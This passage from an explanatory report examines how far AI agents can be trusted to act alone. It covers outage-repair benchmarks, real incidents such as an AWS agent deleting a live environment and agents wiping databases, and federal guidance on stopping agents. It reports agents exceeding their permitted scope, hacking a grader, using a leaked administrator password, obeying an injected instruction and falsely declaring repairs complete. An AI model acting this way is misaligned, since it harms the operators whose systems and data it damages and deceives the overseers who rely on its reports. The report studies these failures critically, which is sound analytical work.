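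Few of these concerns have much to do with whether the AI shares a clinician's values. A paramedic might agree with every priority in the software and still refuse to use it because it could fail in the rain, or because it isn't clear who would be held responsible for a death.

Hou and colleagues attach most importance to situational awareness: noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Crews depend on it to coordinate, often without saying much. The researchers cite earlier research in which people who passively monitored an automated system noticed failures more slowly than people doing the task themselves. If an AI watched the vital signs, a paramedic might miss a small change in the patient and be less able to take over when the AI failed. A medic who delegates triage could lose the same awareness, so delegating the first ten casualties may make it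 harder for the medic to take over triage for the eleventh.

Interviews can't show how often any of this would happen, because people sometimes reject a tool in an interview but come to depend on it at work, or the reverse. Still, interviews identify conditions that a study of delegation should include, such as a failing sensor or a patient who doesn't fit the protocol.

### Delegation with nobody in the loop

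The second phase of In the Moment began in April 2025 and goes further than asking medics which AI they prefer. Kitware describes its goal as "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which a person hands over the decision and doesn't supervise it. The studies of medics provide little evidence for this step, because participants reviewed an AI's decisions before saying whether they trusted it. With off-the-loop delegation, nobody would review the decisions before they took effect. Legal requirements for human oversight may also rule out this kind of delegation for some uses.

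The second phase also extends the work to cyber defence, where the competing values are confidentiality, integrity and availability. If an intruder is copying patient records from a hospital's server, disconnecting the server protects the patients' privacy, but doctors lose access to the records mid-treatment. Two security officers could understand the attack equally well and still disagree about what to do. Kitware is testing AI agents on such problems in simulated networks and training its software to predict which values matter in each case.

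Competence should be easier to measure in cyber defence than in triage, because engineers can replay an attack and see whether the intruder got the records. An agent could also start by blocking one account, which is easy to undo, whereas a medic can't undo the harm of leaving a bleeding patient for too long.

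## AI agents repairing software outages in tests

Researchers can test an AI agent's competence more directly on software outages than on battlefield triage, because they can recreate the same outage for every agent and check whether each repair works. In a live service, the on-call engineer first learns of an outage from a stream of automatic alerts. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the engineer then has to decide whether noisy alerts mean a real incident, which symptoms belong together, what changed, and how to fix it. The engineer might restore the previous version of the software, correct a setting or write new code, and then has to confirm that the service has recovered.

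Many earlier tests graded AI agents only on diagnosis (finding the cause of an outage), not on remediation (restoring the service). Newer tests let the agent change a running system, and their results suggest that a good diagnosis often doesn't lead to a safe repair.

### Breaking a working system on purpose

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 repair tasks built from three applications: a workplace chat system modelled on Slack (13 tasks), business-management software (six) and an online shop (one). Each application runs on Kubernetes, software that manages an application's parts across a group of computers. The researchers measured how each application performs when healthy, then planted a fault, such as a wrong setting or a defect in the code, while simulated customers kept using the application.

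The agent gets a short description of the problem, read-only access to measurements and logs, and narrow permission to make changes. It has an hour but can declare the repair finished sooner. Two checks follow:

- **Recovery:** for three minutes, the test measures how many requests succeed and how quickly.
- **Safety:** the test restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger to find out whether the repair lasts. It also fails any agent that damaged protected data or made changes outside the permitted scope.

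A trial counts as a pass only if the agent passes both the recovery check and the safety check. For example, an agent that cleared a backlog of unsent messages by deleting them might pass the recovery check but would fail the safety check. On each of the 20 tasks, Fu and colleagues also ran a scripted repair and an agent that did nothing. The script always passed and the idle agent always failed, so every task has a solution and no fault clears up by itself.

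They tested ten models, three times per task at each available level of reasoning effort, for a total of 3,000 trials.

| Model | Developer | Trials passed, all effort levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 44% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 31% |
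| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 28% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 26% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 26% |

The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort level, passed about 64% of its trials, though the paper also gives this figure as 60% and 65%. The list leaves out the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 and all of Google's models, so the best current agents may do better.

The agents were also uneven across tasks, another example of fractionated expertise that an average doesn't show. On one chat-system task, GPT-6 Astra failed all 15 trials and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 13. On another, Astra passed 14 and Opus 5.5 only 4. Scores are also lower when an agent must pass the same task repeatedly. Astra's chance of passing a task five times in a row averaged 33%, which matters to a company that expects the same fault every month.

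### Complete fixes that still failed

The agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes and made the other correct changes almost immediately afterwards. In 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with usable records, the agent applied the whole known fix, but only 59% of those 1,638 trials passed.

About half of the other 672 failed only the recovery check. In some, the agent declared success while a service was still restarting or a queue was still draining. More often, the agent had not cleaned up damage left by the fault, such as duplicate records. Most of these systems did not recover during the three minutes of measurement. If the agent had waited, it would have seen that there was more to do, although waiting alone would not have repaired the systems.

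Nearly all the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent kept changing things. In 38 trials, for example, it set the limit on database connections correctly and then raised it too far.

| What the agent did after the complete fix | Trials | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing more | 638 | 70% |
| Made further changes | 931 | 53% |
| Declared success within 2 minutes | 441 | 72% |
| Declared success after 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 60% |
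| Declared success after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 19% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should test a repair under load and then leave it alone. The advice is sensible, but the table doesn't prove that restraint causes success. An agent that still sees errors has good reason to keep working, so the longest trials may be the ones where the repair was already going badly. The researchers also compared trials within the same task, but that shows only that hard tasks aren't the whole explanation.

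Twelve of the tasks had more than one planted fault. In 595 trials on these tasks, the agent made only some of the necessary changes. It declared the repair complete in 549 of those trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues had a hidden process undo the agent's repair about once a second, so that no repair could last. The agent still reported success in 11 of 17 runs. Each time, it had tried writing to the database and happened to succeed just before the fault returned. Repeating the write for a minute would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

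More reasoning did little to help. Across the eight models with five effort levels, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, a difference small enough to be chance, while the average cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, similarly found that models that took more steps were not more accurate in a test of diagnosis alone.

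### Restoring service by changing the wrong thing

Fu and colleagues sorted 1,948 failures by cause. In 448 of them, the agent changed a setting the task did not permit it to change. Most often, the setting was in a different part of the system from the fault. In 57 cases the agent changed the right setting but set it beyond the allowed limit, and in 51 it changed protected settings on the database server.

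By another of the paper's counts, agents restored service in 2,129 trials but failed the safety check in 990 of them, or 46%. On one task about failing chat messages, all 150 trials restored service and only 15 were safe. A company that judged its agent by whether the service came back would have seen a perfect record. (The paper's counts don't fully agree with one another. This one implies 1,861 failures, not 1,948.)

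Some of these violations might be harmless in practice. The agents couldn't see the checks, and a real employer might allow some of the forbidden changes. The agents also had nobody to ask when they were unsure.

Failing each of the two checks affects a different term in the inequality for acting without approval. A repair that doesn't work but does no damage mainly prolongs the outage, at a cost of *c* per minute, while one that corrupts customer records causes the loss *L*. An overall pass rate doesn't separate these failures, so the best configuration's 36% failure rate is not the error rate *p*.

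A more striking case of overstepping occurred in an earlier version of the test, when Claude Opus 5 broke into the part of the system that graded its work. The instructions for submitting a repair were incomplete, and Fu and colleagues blame their own poor setup for the break-in. It is still a good reason to enforce an agent's limits through technical permissions as well as instructions.

### From a missing setting to a failed repair

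*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems, including hardware faults and distracting minor disturbances that clear up on their own. It tested three agents running on older models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5). The agents correctly diagnosed 38% to 73% of failures and fixed 40% to 79%, depending on the agent, model and amount of distraction.

In one problem, an online shop's front end, the part that customers use, has lost a setting it needs to send requests. Stratus, a specialised repair agent, starts by investigating. Agents in this test typically ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before changing anything. Stratus finds another component with a low memory limit, which could plausibly cause trouble, submits that as its diagnosis, and raises the limit. The command works, but the shop is still broken because the front end still lacks its setting. Neither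 Stratus nor Claude Code, a general coding agent, inspected the front end in any run.

In another problem, Clark and colleagues set an invalid password on a database, and a service that depended on it kept crashing. The agents did see that the service reached the database over the network but then failed to connect properly, which fits a wrong password and not a lack of memory. They often blamed memory anyway. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times before settling on the memory explanation.

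Clark and colleagues call this a greedy approach, because the agent stops looking as soon as it finds a plausible fault. They expect a human engineer to consider several explanations. Klein's fire commanders rarely compared options either, but the officer above the basement fire retreated once the signs no longer matched the fire he expected. The agents in the password problem also had a sign that didn't match what they expected, but they explained it away.

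### Where agents resemble experts

Some of the agents' successes do look like expert recognition. One sign is correct action within a few minutes, although speed alone doesn't show how an agent reached its decision. Clark and colleagues also found that agents often recognized a familiar symptom and took an action that worked, but didn't understand the cause. Agents fixed 68% to 89% of failures when their diagnosis was right and 22% to 62% when it was wrong. A fix can work despite a wrong diagnosis because some actions, such as a restart, can cure several different faults.

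Agents also sometimes detected that a repair had failed. Stratus averaged 3.8 repair attempts when its first diagnosis was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. It can undo a failed attempt and try again, which Clark and colleagues credit for its high repair rate. An agent with an undo function can reasonably act on a first impression, provided that the action really is reversible.

The agents often failed to recognize less familiar faults. Stratus running Claude Sonnet 4.6 both diagnosed and fixed 64% of failures on problems taken from older tests, but only 18% on 13 problems of kinds new to this sort of test. In one of the new problems, a faulty disk returned occasional read errors. An experienced engineer would probably have checked the disk, but in nine runs without distractions the agents never identified it as the cause and blamed the application or its users instead.

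The agents mostly lacked the later part of a commander's skill, changing course when an expectation fails. If an agent recorded the expected result before each repair, it could also tell when to stop making changes. None of these tests compared agents with and without such a rule, so its benefit is still a guess.

### The right diagnosis and the wrong remedy

In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) most directly measured the gap between diagnosing a failure and fixing it. They gave language models the records of 302 incidents in a demonstration web shop and asked for a diagnosis and a recovery action. The strongest group, five models with a retrieval system that added relevant material to each question, named the faulty service in at least 91% of incidents. But even when these models correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, they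 chose an invalid action in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases, depending on the model.

The models did worst on faults in DNS, the directory that turns a service's name into a network address. If the shop's cart service can't look up another service's address, the obvious remedy of restarting the cart service doesn't fix the lookup. The models located at least 88% of these faults, but none proposed a valid repair for any. They did much better where the obvious remedy was correct, such as adding copies of an overloaded service.

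The scoring may exaggerate the gap. Qi and colleagues marked an action as valid only if it matched an approved plan for that incident, and about 30% of the invalid plans named a plausible action but didn't meet the approved plan's other requirements. DNS faults also made up nearly a third of the incidents. Without them, Qwen, one of the models, chose a valid action in 71% of incidents, up from 48%.

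The researchers then carried out Qwen's plans on a live copy of the shop. All 146 plans they had marked as valid restored the service. They didn't count recoveries from plans they had marked as invalid, so the experiment can't show how many of those would have worked.

Tian and colleagues found a similar gap under much heavier pressure. Their test introduces about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at any time, and gives the agent a turn every two minutes. Most faults disappear after four to 12 minutes, whether or not anyone has repaired them. The best method, a fixed table of rules that used no AI, repaired 2.4% of the faults in time.

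One fault was an invalid version label on part of an online shop, which the agent could fix by restoring the previous version. Claude Code found the right service but first tried two settings changes that didn't help and then a patch that the system rejected. It restored the previous version at minute 52 of the run, and the fault expired at minute 54, before the repair had taken effect. Another agent, facing the same kind of fault in a different shop, restored the previous version three minutes after the fault began, and the service was healthy again within another five minutes.

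These results provide little evidence about the best current agents, because Tian and colleagues chose two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and used them even to run Claude Code. The workload was also deliberately extreme. One of the same agents repaired half the faults in shorter runs with only five faults, which lasted until the end of the run unless repaired.

### Measuring the risk of an intervention

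Tian and colleagues also measure **intervention risk**, the share of an agent's actions that go beyond the affected part of the system or break an explicit safety rule:

risk = (*o* + *f*) / (*e* + *f*)

Here *e* is the number of actions the agent carried out, *o* is how many of those fell outside the incident's scope, and *f* is the number of forbidden actions it attempted. If an agent carries out 20 actions, three of them on unrelated services, and also tries to read a protected password, its risk is 4/21, or 19%. In the main test, risk ranged from 0% to 35%. No agent attempted a forbidden action, so all of the risk came from actions outside the incident's scope.

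The measure has the advantage of being based on recorded actions rather than another model's opinion, but it shows only where the agent acted, not whether the action was right. One method had a risk of only 1.5%, yet users had about 50% more failed or slow requests with it than when nobody intervened. This comparison relies on a single recording without intervention for each application, so the exact figure is uncertain. An agent can also score well without repairing anything, as Claude Code did in this test with zero risk and no faults repaired.

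A company deciding whether to let an agent act alone therefore needs at least one more measurement: how much the agent harms users compared with leaving the system untouched. Several methods in this test caused more harm than inaction with one model and less with the other.

### Human database administrators against agents

Low scores for AI agents don't mean much if people would also fail. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare comparison with human experts, using 106 scenarios on a working PostgreSQL database. Human database administrators safely repaired 99 scenarios (93.4%), while the best automated system safely repaired 19 (17.9%).

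Six of the eight automated systems were based on general-purpose models, and the other two were specialised database agents running on GPT-5.5. The comparison dates from July 2026, before the GPT-6 models that Fu and colleagues tested, and the gap may have narrowed since. The difference between the 17.9% and the 64% from Incident-Arena is not evidence of progress, because the tasks, permissions and scoring are all different.

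The average automated system diagnosed the fault correctly in 32.7% of runs, achieved the required outcome in 19.6% and did so safely in 12.4%. Roughly a third of its apparent successes were unsafe, fairly close to the 46% in Incident-Arena. Safe repairs fell from 19.6% of runs on easy scenarios to 7.6% on hard ones.

The human result suggests that an expert's approval could be worth waiting for under the inequality, since someone who can repair nearly every fault safely should also recognise many bad repairs. But reviewing an agent's proposal is a different task from fixing a database, and an administrator who has just woken up and has two minutes to read a command may catch far fewer mistakes than one who has investigated the fault.

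### What planted faults leave out

All of these tests use few applications. Qi and colleagues used one demonstration shop, and Incident-Arena has a single task in its online shop. Many of the applications are public, so models may have learned about them in training. A large bank's payment system, by contrast, may have old components that only two engineers understand and that no agent has practised on.

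Planted faults are also easier to recognise than some natural ones. Tian and colleagues accepted a code or configuration change as a fault only if it soon caused a certain number of errors or a restart. This makes scoring fair, but it excludes faults such as a defect that silently miscalculates one customer's interest for six months. *DiagDBench* (2026) is closer to practice because it bases some of its database problems on records of real diagnoses in companies. Its agents also had persistent difficulties. But a test can only include faults that somebody has already thought of or seen. A loose camera cable exposed the same limit in the racing drones.

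The tests almost never include a case in which the right action is to do nothing. Fu and colleagues compared Incident-Arena with 12 other tests and found only one that fully grades agents on healthy systems. That test uses recorded data, so the agent can't change anything. In Incident-Arena, doing nothing always fails. The brief disturbances in SREGym partly fill this gap, but they always occur alongside a real fault.

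Suppose an agent receives 100 alerts in a month and only ten need a repair. It acts on every alert, fixes eight of the ten real faults, and breaks something with 5% of its 90 needless changes. It would score 80% on a test containing only real faults, but it would cause four or five new incidents a month in service. The designers of Auto GCAS worried about needless pull-ups for the same reason.

The agents in these tests also work alone, with no engineer to consult and no colleague changing the same system at the same time. The results are therefore evidence about *p*, the agent's unaided error rate, but not about *q*, the error rate with human approval.

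Test builders usually give agents fuller information than they would get in real use. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows Claude Code through eight real database incidents at a large technology company. Five of the incidents depended on several processes using the database at once. In all five, the agent lacked access to some of the live information it needed, and its first attempt failed.

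## AI agents repairing software outages in live service

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let an AI agent make changes to a live system. Customers in part of mainland China then lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows their AWS spending. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about whether the agent was to blame.

### The Cost Explorer outage

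The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times account based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, so Kiro had the engineer's permissions. The engineer also didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. Nobody has published the exact day, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives the approximate date as 15 December.

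Amazon replied around 20 February 2026 with the first of two public corrections, according to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026). It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and argued that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. It added that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, neither confirming nor denying the 13 hours. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

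Employees told the newspaper about a second outage, involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon said the claim that this outage affected AWS was entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the outage had happened, but in another part of Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. The engineer's role made the deletion possible, and Kiro chose to do it. Narrowing the role, as AWS would for a careless engineer, addresses only part of the problem, because a company also relies on engineers not to do everything their permissions allow. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) guesses that an engineer would scrap and rebuild an environment only in dire circumstances. Rebuilding is often sensible in a test system that nobody is using, and an agent may not distinguish that from a live system. This is a reason to give an agent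 fewer permissions than the engineer who runs it.

Amazon's remedy makes sense under either account. It now requires a colleague to review access to live systems, which suggests that such review was previously missing or optional in at least some cases. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", but a fault in a spending report is rarely urgent. The value of *c* in the inequality for acting without approval was therefore probably tiny, and waiting ten minutes for a review would have done little harm compared with the 13-hour outage it could have prevented.

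A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links one of them to inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an old wiki. A briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend of incidents, but Fortune (2026) reports that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Ars Technica (2026) reported that Amazon would now require a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI help. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. If the wiki account is right, a person presumably acted on the agent's advice, so having a human make the decision didn't prevent the error.

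### An agent on call at Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic has described a success in nearly as much detail. In *Claude on call*, the engineer Sachin Malhotra describes an agent that is the first to respond when the company's systems for testing and releasing code break.

At ten one night, a colleague told Malhotra that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. He asked the agent, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude, what it could see. It found that the tests had disappeared that morning, when a feature flag came on. A feature flag is a switch that turns part of a program on or off without new code. The agent said it was safe to switch the flag back off, and Malhotra asked his colleague to do so. Three minutes later, the agent reported that the tests were no longer being skipped and that errors had returned to their usual level. Malhotra says a problem like this used to take him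 about an hour.

The agent diagnosed the fault and checked the repair, but a human colleague made the only change, which was to switch the flag off. If that had been a mistake, the colleague could have switched it back on at once.

According to Malhotra, the median time from the start of an incident to the agent's first analysis is 14 minutes, and the quickest analyses identify the cause in four minutes or less. Malhotra acknowledges that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time, but Anthropic, which sells the product, doesn't say how often the first analysis was right or how much sooner incidents now end.

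A typical wait of 14 minutes for a first analysis is fine for a broken test system, which mainly stops engineers from releasing code, but it would be slow for the failed payment system in the earlier example, which cost $5,000 a minute. The engineer in that example needed 12 minutes to approve a repair, so she would be at her desk before the analysis typically arrived. An agent that acts alone saves time only if it can work out what to do before a person is ready to help.

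### What companies let agents do alone

Malhotra's agent decides on its own, following written rules, whether an alert can wait until morning. His example is a rule to page an engineer if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a planned release. The table combines his arrangement with recommendations from LeadDev, a publication for software engineers.

| Permission | Examples | Source |
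|---|---|---|
| Alone | Read logs and measurements, post a diagnosis, page an engineer | Anthropic |
| Alone | Run a fix that engineers wrote in advance, such as for a full disk | LeadDev |
| Alone | Change how many users get a new feature, depending on whether errors appear | Anthropic |
| After a person agrees | Put a code fix into service | Anthropic |
| After a person agrees | Add capacity or take machines out of use | Anthropic |
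| Never | Delete a database | LeadDev |

Prewritten fixes have the longest track record. LeadDev notes that Facebook's software has been rebooting servers automatically for years, but that software chooses from a short list of these fixes, whereas an AI agent can devise a new one. LeadDev recommends starting an agent in an advisory role, where it receives the same information as the engineers and proposes fixes but can't apply them until its proposals have proved reliable.

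A separate agent at Anthropic handles the gradual release of new features. Malhotra gave it his own permissions, much as AWS did with Kiro. Its usual actions are easy to reverse, so this may never matter. But if it misunderstood a task, those permissions would not confine it to feature flags.

Companies seem to be cautious about letting agents take high-risk actions on their own. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a theCUBE Research survey of 25 technology and security leaders. Nineteen had agents in live use, and none of the 19 let agents take high-risk actions without a person. The sample is so small that, even if it were random, the true share allowing such actions could be as high as about 15%. Only four of the 25 had tested their response to an incident involving an agent, and 11 admitted that they could not fully reconstruct what an agent had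 done across their systems.

An agent that acts "with approval" can also act without a person reviewing each fix. At an AWS conference in December 2026, the president of NeuBird, which sells a repair agent, said it could roll out a security patch in "milliseconds to seconds", subject to the customer's approvals (Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*). A person can't review a patch that quickly, so those approvals would have to be automatic or given in advance.

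### Should the agent respond first?

The software engineer Boris Tane wants agents to take over most of the work of repairing outages. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), he argues that companies designed their alerts around people's limited attention. To avoid waking engineers too often, companies set alarms to go off only for large problems and miss the small changes that come before them. An agent can look at every alert, so a company could run thousands of checks instead of fifty.

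In Tane's scheme, the agent closes false alarms and investigates the rest. If it can fix the fault, it either runs an automatic repair or writes a code change for an engineer to accept or reject. It pages a person only when a problem is "genuinely novel", with the evidence already collected. Tane is building a company that sells this kind of product, but his argument doesn't depend on that, because on-call engineers do spend much of the night on alarms that need no action.

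Tane suggests a two-week trial. A team picks its noisiest alert, has an agent post its analysis before any engineer looks, and counts how often the engineers conclude something the agent didn't. This is safe and easy to run, but a weak test. An alert that everyone ignores is probably a false alarm nearly every time, so an agent that always answered "no action needed" would do well. The engineers also see the agent's answer before forming their own, which makes agreement more likely. A better trial would hide the agent's analysis until the engineer has written their own, and include some faults planted by the team.

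Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He accepts that agents will repair many faults, but worries about the complex incident that an agent can't handle and makes worse by trying to fix it. People join only after several failed repairs. They then have to understand the original fault, which was already too hard for the agent, and everything the agent has changed since. They may even have to work against the agent as it keeps attempting repairs.

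Hochstein bases his argument on Ashby's law, a principle from control theory that a controller needs to be complex enough to match the range of situations it has to control. An AI agent may be complex enough to deal with many kinds of outage, but that complexity also makes it hard for people to predict. He points to the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which flight software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. He also cites security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents pursued their goals in ways no colleague would have expected. Those agents weren't repairing an outage, so the incidents support his point about unpredictability better than his forecast about failed repairs.

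Invented figures show how both men could be right. A company has 100 outages a year, and its engineers fix each in an hour. If agents respond first, 95 of the outages take ten minutes each and the other five get worse. Total downtime still falls unless those five last more than about 17 hours on average. Tane is clearly right if every minute of downtime does the same harm. But a bank that can't make payments for 17 hours may do its customers far more damage than one that is down for an hour on 17 separate days.

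The disagreement depends mostly on whether an agent can tell that a problem is new to it. Tane's scheme requires this ability, but the test results are discouraging. In Incident-Arena, agents that had made only some of the necessary repairs usually declared the job complete, and an agent that does so wouldn't page anyone.

A company can set fixed limits on the agent instead of relying on its judgement. It can allow one attempted repair and page an engineer automatically if the service hasn't recovered within, say, five minutes. It can also block the agent from making changes as soon as a person joins, so that the two don't interfere with each other. These rules limit the number of bad repairs, but the first one can still do serious damage.

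### Engineers with less practice

Under Tane's scheme, an engineer's job is mainly to judge the agent's work. In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (2026), Sylvain Kalache, a former LinkedIn engineer, argues that the intuition behind such judgement, a sense of how a system fails, comes from handling routine incidents, when mistakes do less harm. If agents resolve those, engineers will have less practice when they face the hard ones. He predicts that the average repair will get faster but complex repairs will take much longer.

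The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She pointed out that automation takes away operators' routine practice but leaves them responsible for abnormal situations. Operators therefore need more training, and she recommended simulators and regular periods of manual control.

Kalache offers no measurements of engineers' skills before and after they began using agents. His main example is TransAsia Flight 235, which lost power in one engine shortly after take-off. The crew misidentified the problem, and the aircraft crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. The crash shows how badly people can handle a rare failure, but not that automation had eroded the crew's skill.

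Anthropic's account contains some evidence that engineers are losing the chance to practice diagnosis. Claude wrote the first report in every recent incident that had one, so engineers on that team now rarely do the first analysis unaided. The company could test whether their skill has declined by planting the same kinds of fault each year and timing engineers who work without the agent.

The agent also depends on the engineers' experience. One of its guides, 617 lines long, sets out the steps Malhotra takes to investigate a particular kind of fault. He made it by troubleshooting a real incident with Claude. If engineers stop investigating, fewer people will be able to write such a guide for the next kind of fault, or notice that an old one is wrong.

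Some routine incidents teach little, though. Clearing a full disk for the fiftieth time probably does little to prepare someone for a corrupted database. Kalache proposes training engineers with realistic simulations, in which they diagnose an outage while also answering the chief executive and customer support. He has an interest in the idea, because Rootly, where he works, developed such exercises with another company. But airlines use the same approach for engine failures, which many pilots never experience outside a simulator.

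### What decides the damage when an agent errs

An agent's mistakes matter less if somebody can undo them. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, recount three real deletions:

- **July 2025:** an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted an app's live database during a declared freeze on changes. It told the owner that he couldn't restore the data, but the platform's rollback did so.
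- **February 2026:** a coding agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club together with its automatic backups. AWS support had another copy, and the data came back a day later.
- **April 2026:** an agent working for PocketOS had trouble with a login, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live database and the backups stored beside it. The hosting provider restored the data from its own backups.

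Each time, the data survived because of a copy or a restore function that the agent couldn't reach. After the third case, the provider changed its system to delay deletions, so they can now be cancelled before they take effect.

Kaya and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, a script rather than an AI made 22 kinds of mistake, such as deleting a table, on four types of database. With the minimum backup that each vendor recommends, they recovered every protected record. But on two of the databases, an administrator account that the script had created survived the recovery, so restoring data doesn't necessarily remove access that an agent has gained.

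In the second experiment, six small AI models worked on tasks containing hidden hazards, on nine types of database and without prepared backups. With the default settings, the share of trials that ended in permanent data loss ranged from 0% on Cassandra (0 of 432 trials) to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Cassandra automatically saves a copy before it deletes or empties a table. The rate of loss varied about as widely between models, from 3.0% to 16.8%, so an operator can't solve the problem just by choosing a better database.

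In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the agent had destroyed only a spare copy of the orders table. The researchers had also cleared MySQL's record of changes before each trial, so a real installation might recover more. But losing the spare copy is still serious, because it may be the only protection against the next mistake. In one task, agents sometimes deleted the backup after being told that the disk was 95% full and asked to free space immediately. A full disk is also LeadDev's example of a straightforward incident, so even a routine repair can put a backup at risk.

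Limiting agents' permissions helped less consistently than backups did. The researchers gave agents the access that vendors recommend for an ordinary application, which usually prevents them from deleting a whole table but still lets them delete its rows. On two databases, this eliminated the loss of original records. On four others, it made almost no difference. One reason was that the researchers had hidden an instruction in a customer support note telling agents to delete records. Some agents obeyed it, and their permissions allowed the deletions.

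Agents also sometimes got around the limits. In 24 of 4,032 trials with narrow permissions, an agent used an administrator password that the researchers had left in a table. One model used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. As PocketOS learned, a company therefore has to keep powerful credentials out of the agent's reach as well as limit the agent's own account.

In at least a fifth of the trials where the agent caused damage, it left no usable account of what it had done, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting. That supports Hochstein's worry about what people will face when they join an incident late. Companies should therefore keep their own record of an agent's actions. The models were much smaller than the best current ones, and the researchers added several of these analyses after seeing the first results, so the exact rates may not apply to the agents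 companies use.

Backups reduce the loss *L* in the inequality, but recovery takes time. If the bank needed 13 hours to rebuild its payment system, it would lose $3.9 million at $5,000 a minute, even if it recovered every record. Calling an action reversible is therefore too vague, since a feature flag takes seconds to switch back, while DataTalks.Club waited a day to recover its data. An agent's permissions should depend on how long it takes to undo an action and whether anyone has practised undoing it.

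### Stopping an agent and letting it resume

In October 2026, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for handling agents that exceed their instructions. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards, the NSA, an intelligence agency, and CISA, which is responsible for civilian cyber defence. That summer, agents from several AI companies had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The advice is mainly for companies that train and evaluate powerful agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to companies that use them.

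The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach explicit or implicit limits. The Kiro outage could qualify if the engineer didn't intend the deletion, even though the permissions allowed it. The definition also covers incidents that harm nobody outside the company, and the agencies want companies to track near misses.

A company should build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly. It should decide in advance how to respond to particular situations, enforce those responses automatically, and hold drills. The agencies also advise companies to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in security settings. On that assumption, a company should expect an agent to run into errors like Amazon's misconfigured role.

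For recovery, the agencies tell companies to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. They cover restoring damaged systems mainly under preparation, which includes keeping clean copies to recover from. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that the agencies call for "shut down policies", warn against relying only on other AI systems to monitor an agent, and want executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

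That last recommendation makes more sense for a training project than for a live outage, where finding an executive could take longer than the repair. The engineer on call should be able to stop the agent without anyone else's approval. A senior person could then decide whether to restart it, since that decision is usually less urgent.

Earlier guidance was written for companies that deploy agents. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May, and its authors included the NSA and ASD’s ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre. As TinyFish quotes it, organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. More detailed rules may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the agency's general guidelines for cybersecurity incidents as future work, along with clarifying what developers, deployers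 and users are each responsible for. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.)

Stopping an agent partway through a repair can do harm. If an engineer stops an agent that has moved half of a bank's accounts to a new database, some payments may go to the old database and some to the new one. The bank could require the agent to work in small steps, each of which leaves the system usable, and to record how to undo the last step. An engineer could then stop it between steps without first understanding the whole repair.

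## How people approve, veto and take over: the experiments

An engineer can stop an agent's bad repair only if she notices the mistake in time. Psychologists studied how often people notice a machine's mistakes long before AI agents existed, mostly with pilots, drivers and students in simulators. Recent experiments with AI agents have produced largely similar results, but few experiments of either kind gave people only seconds to act.

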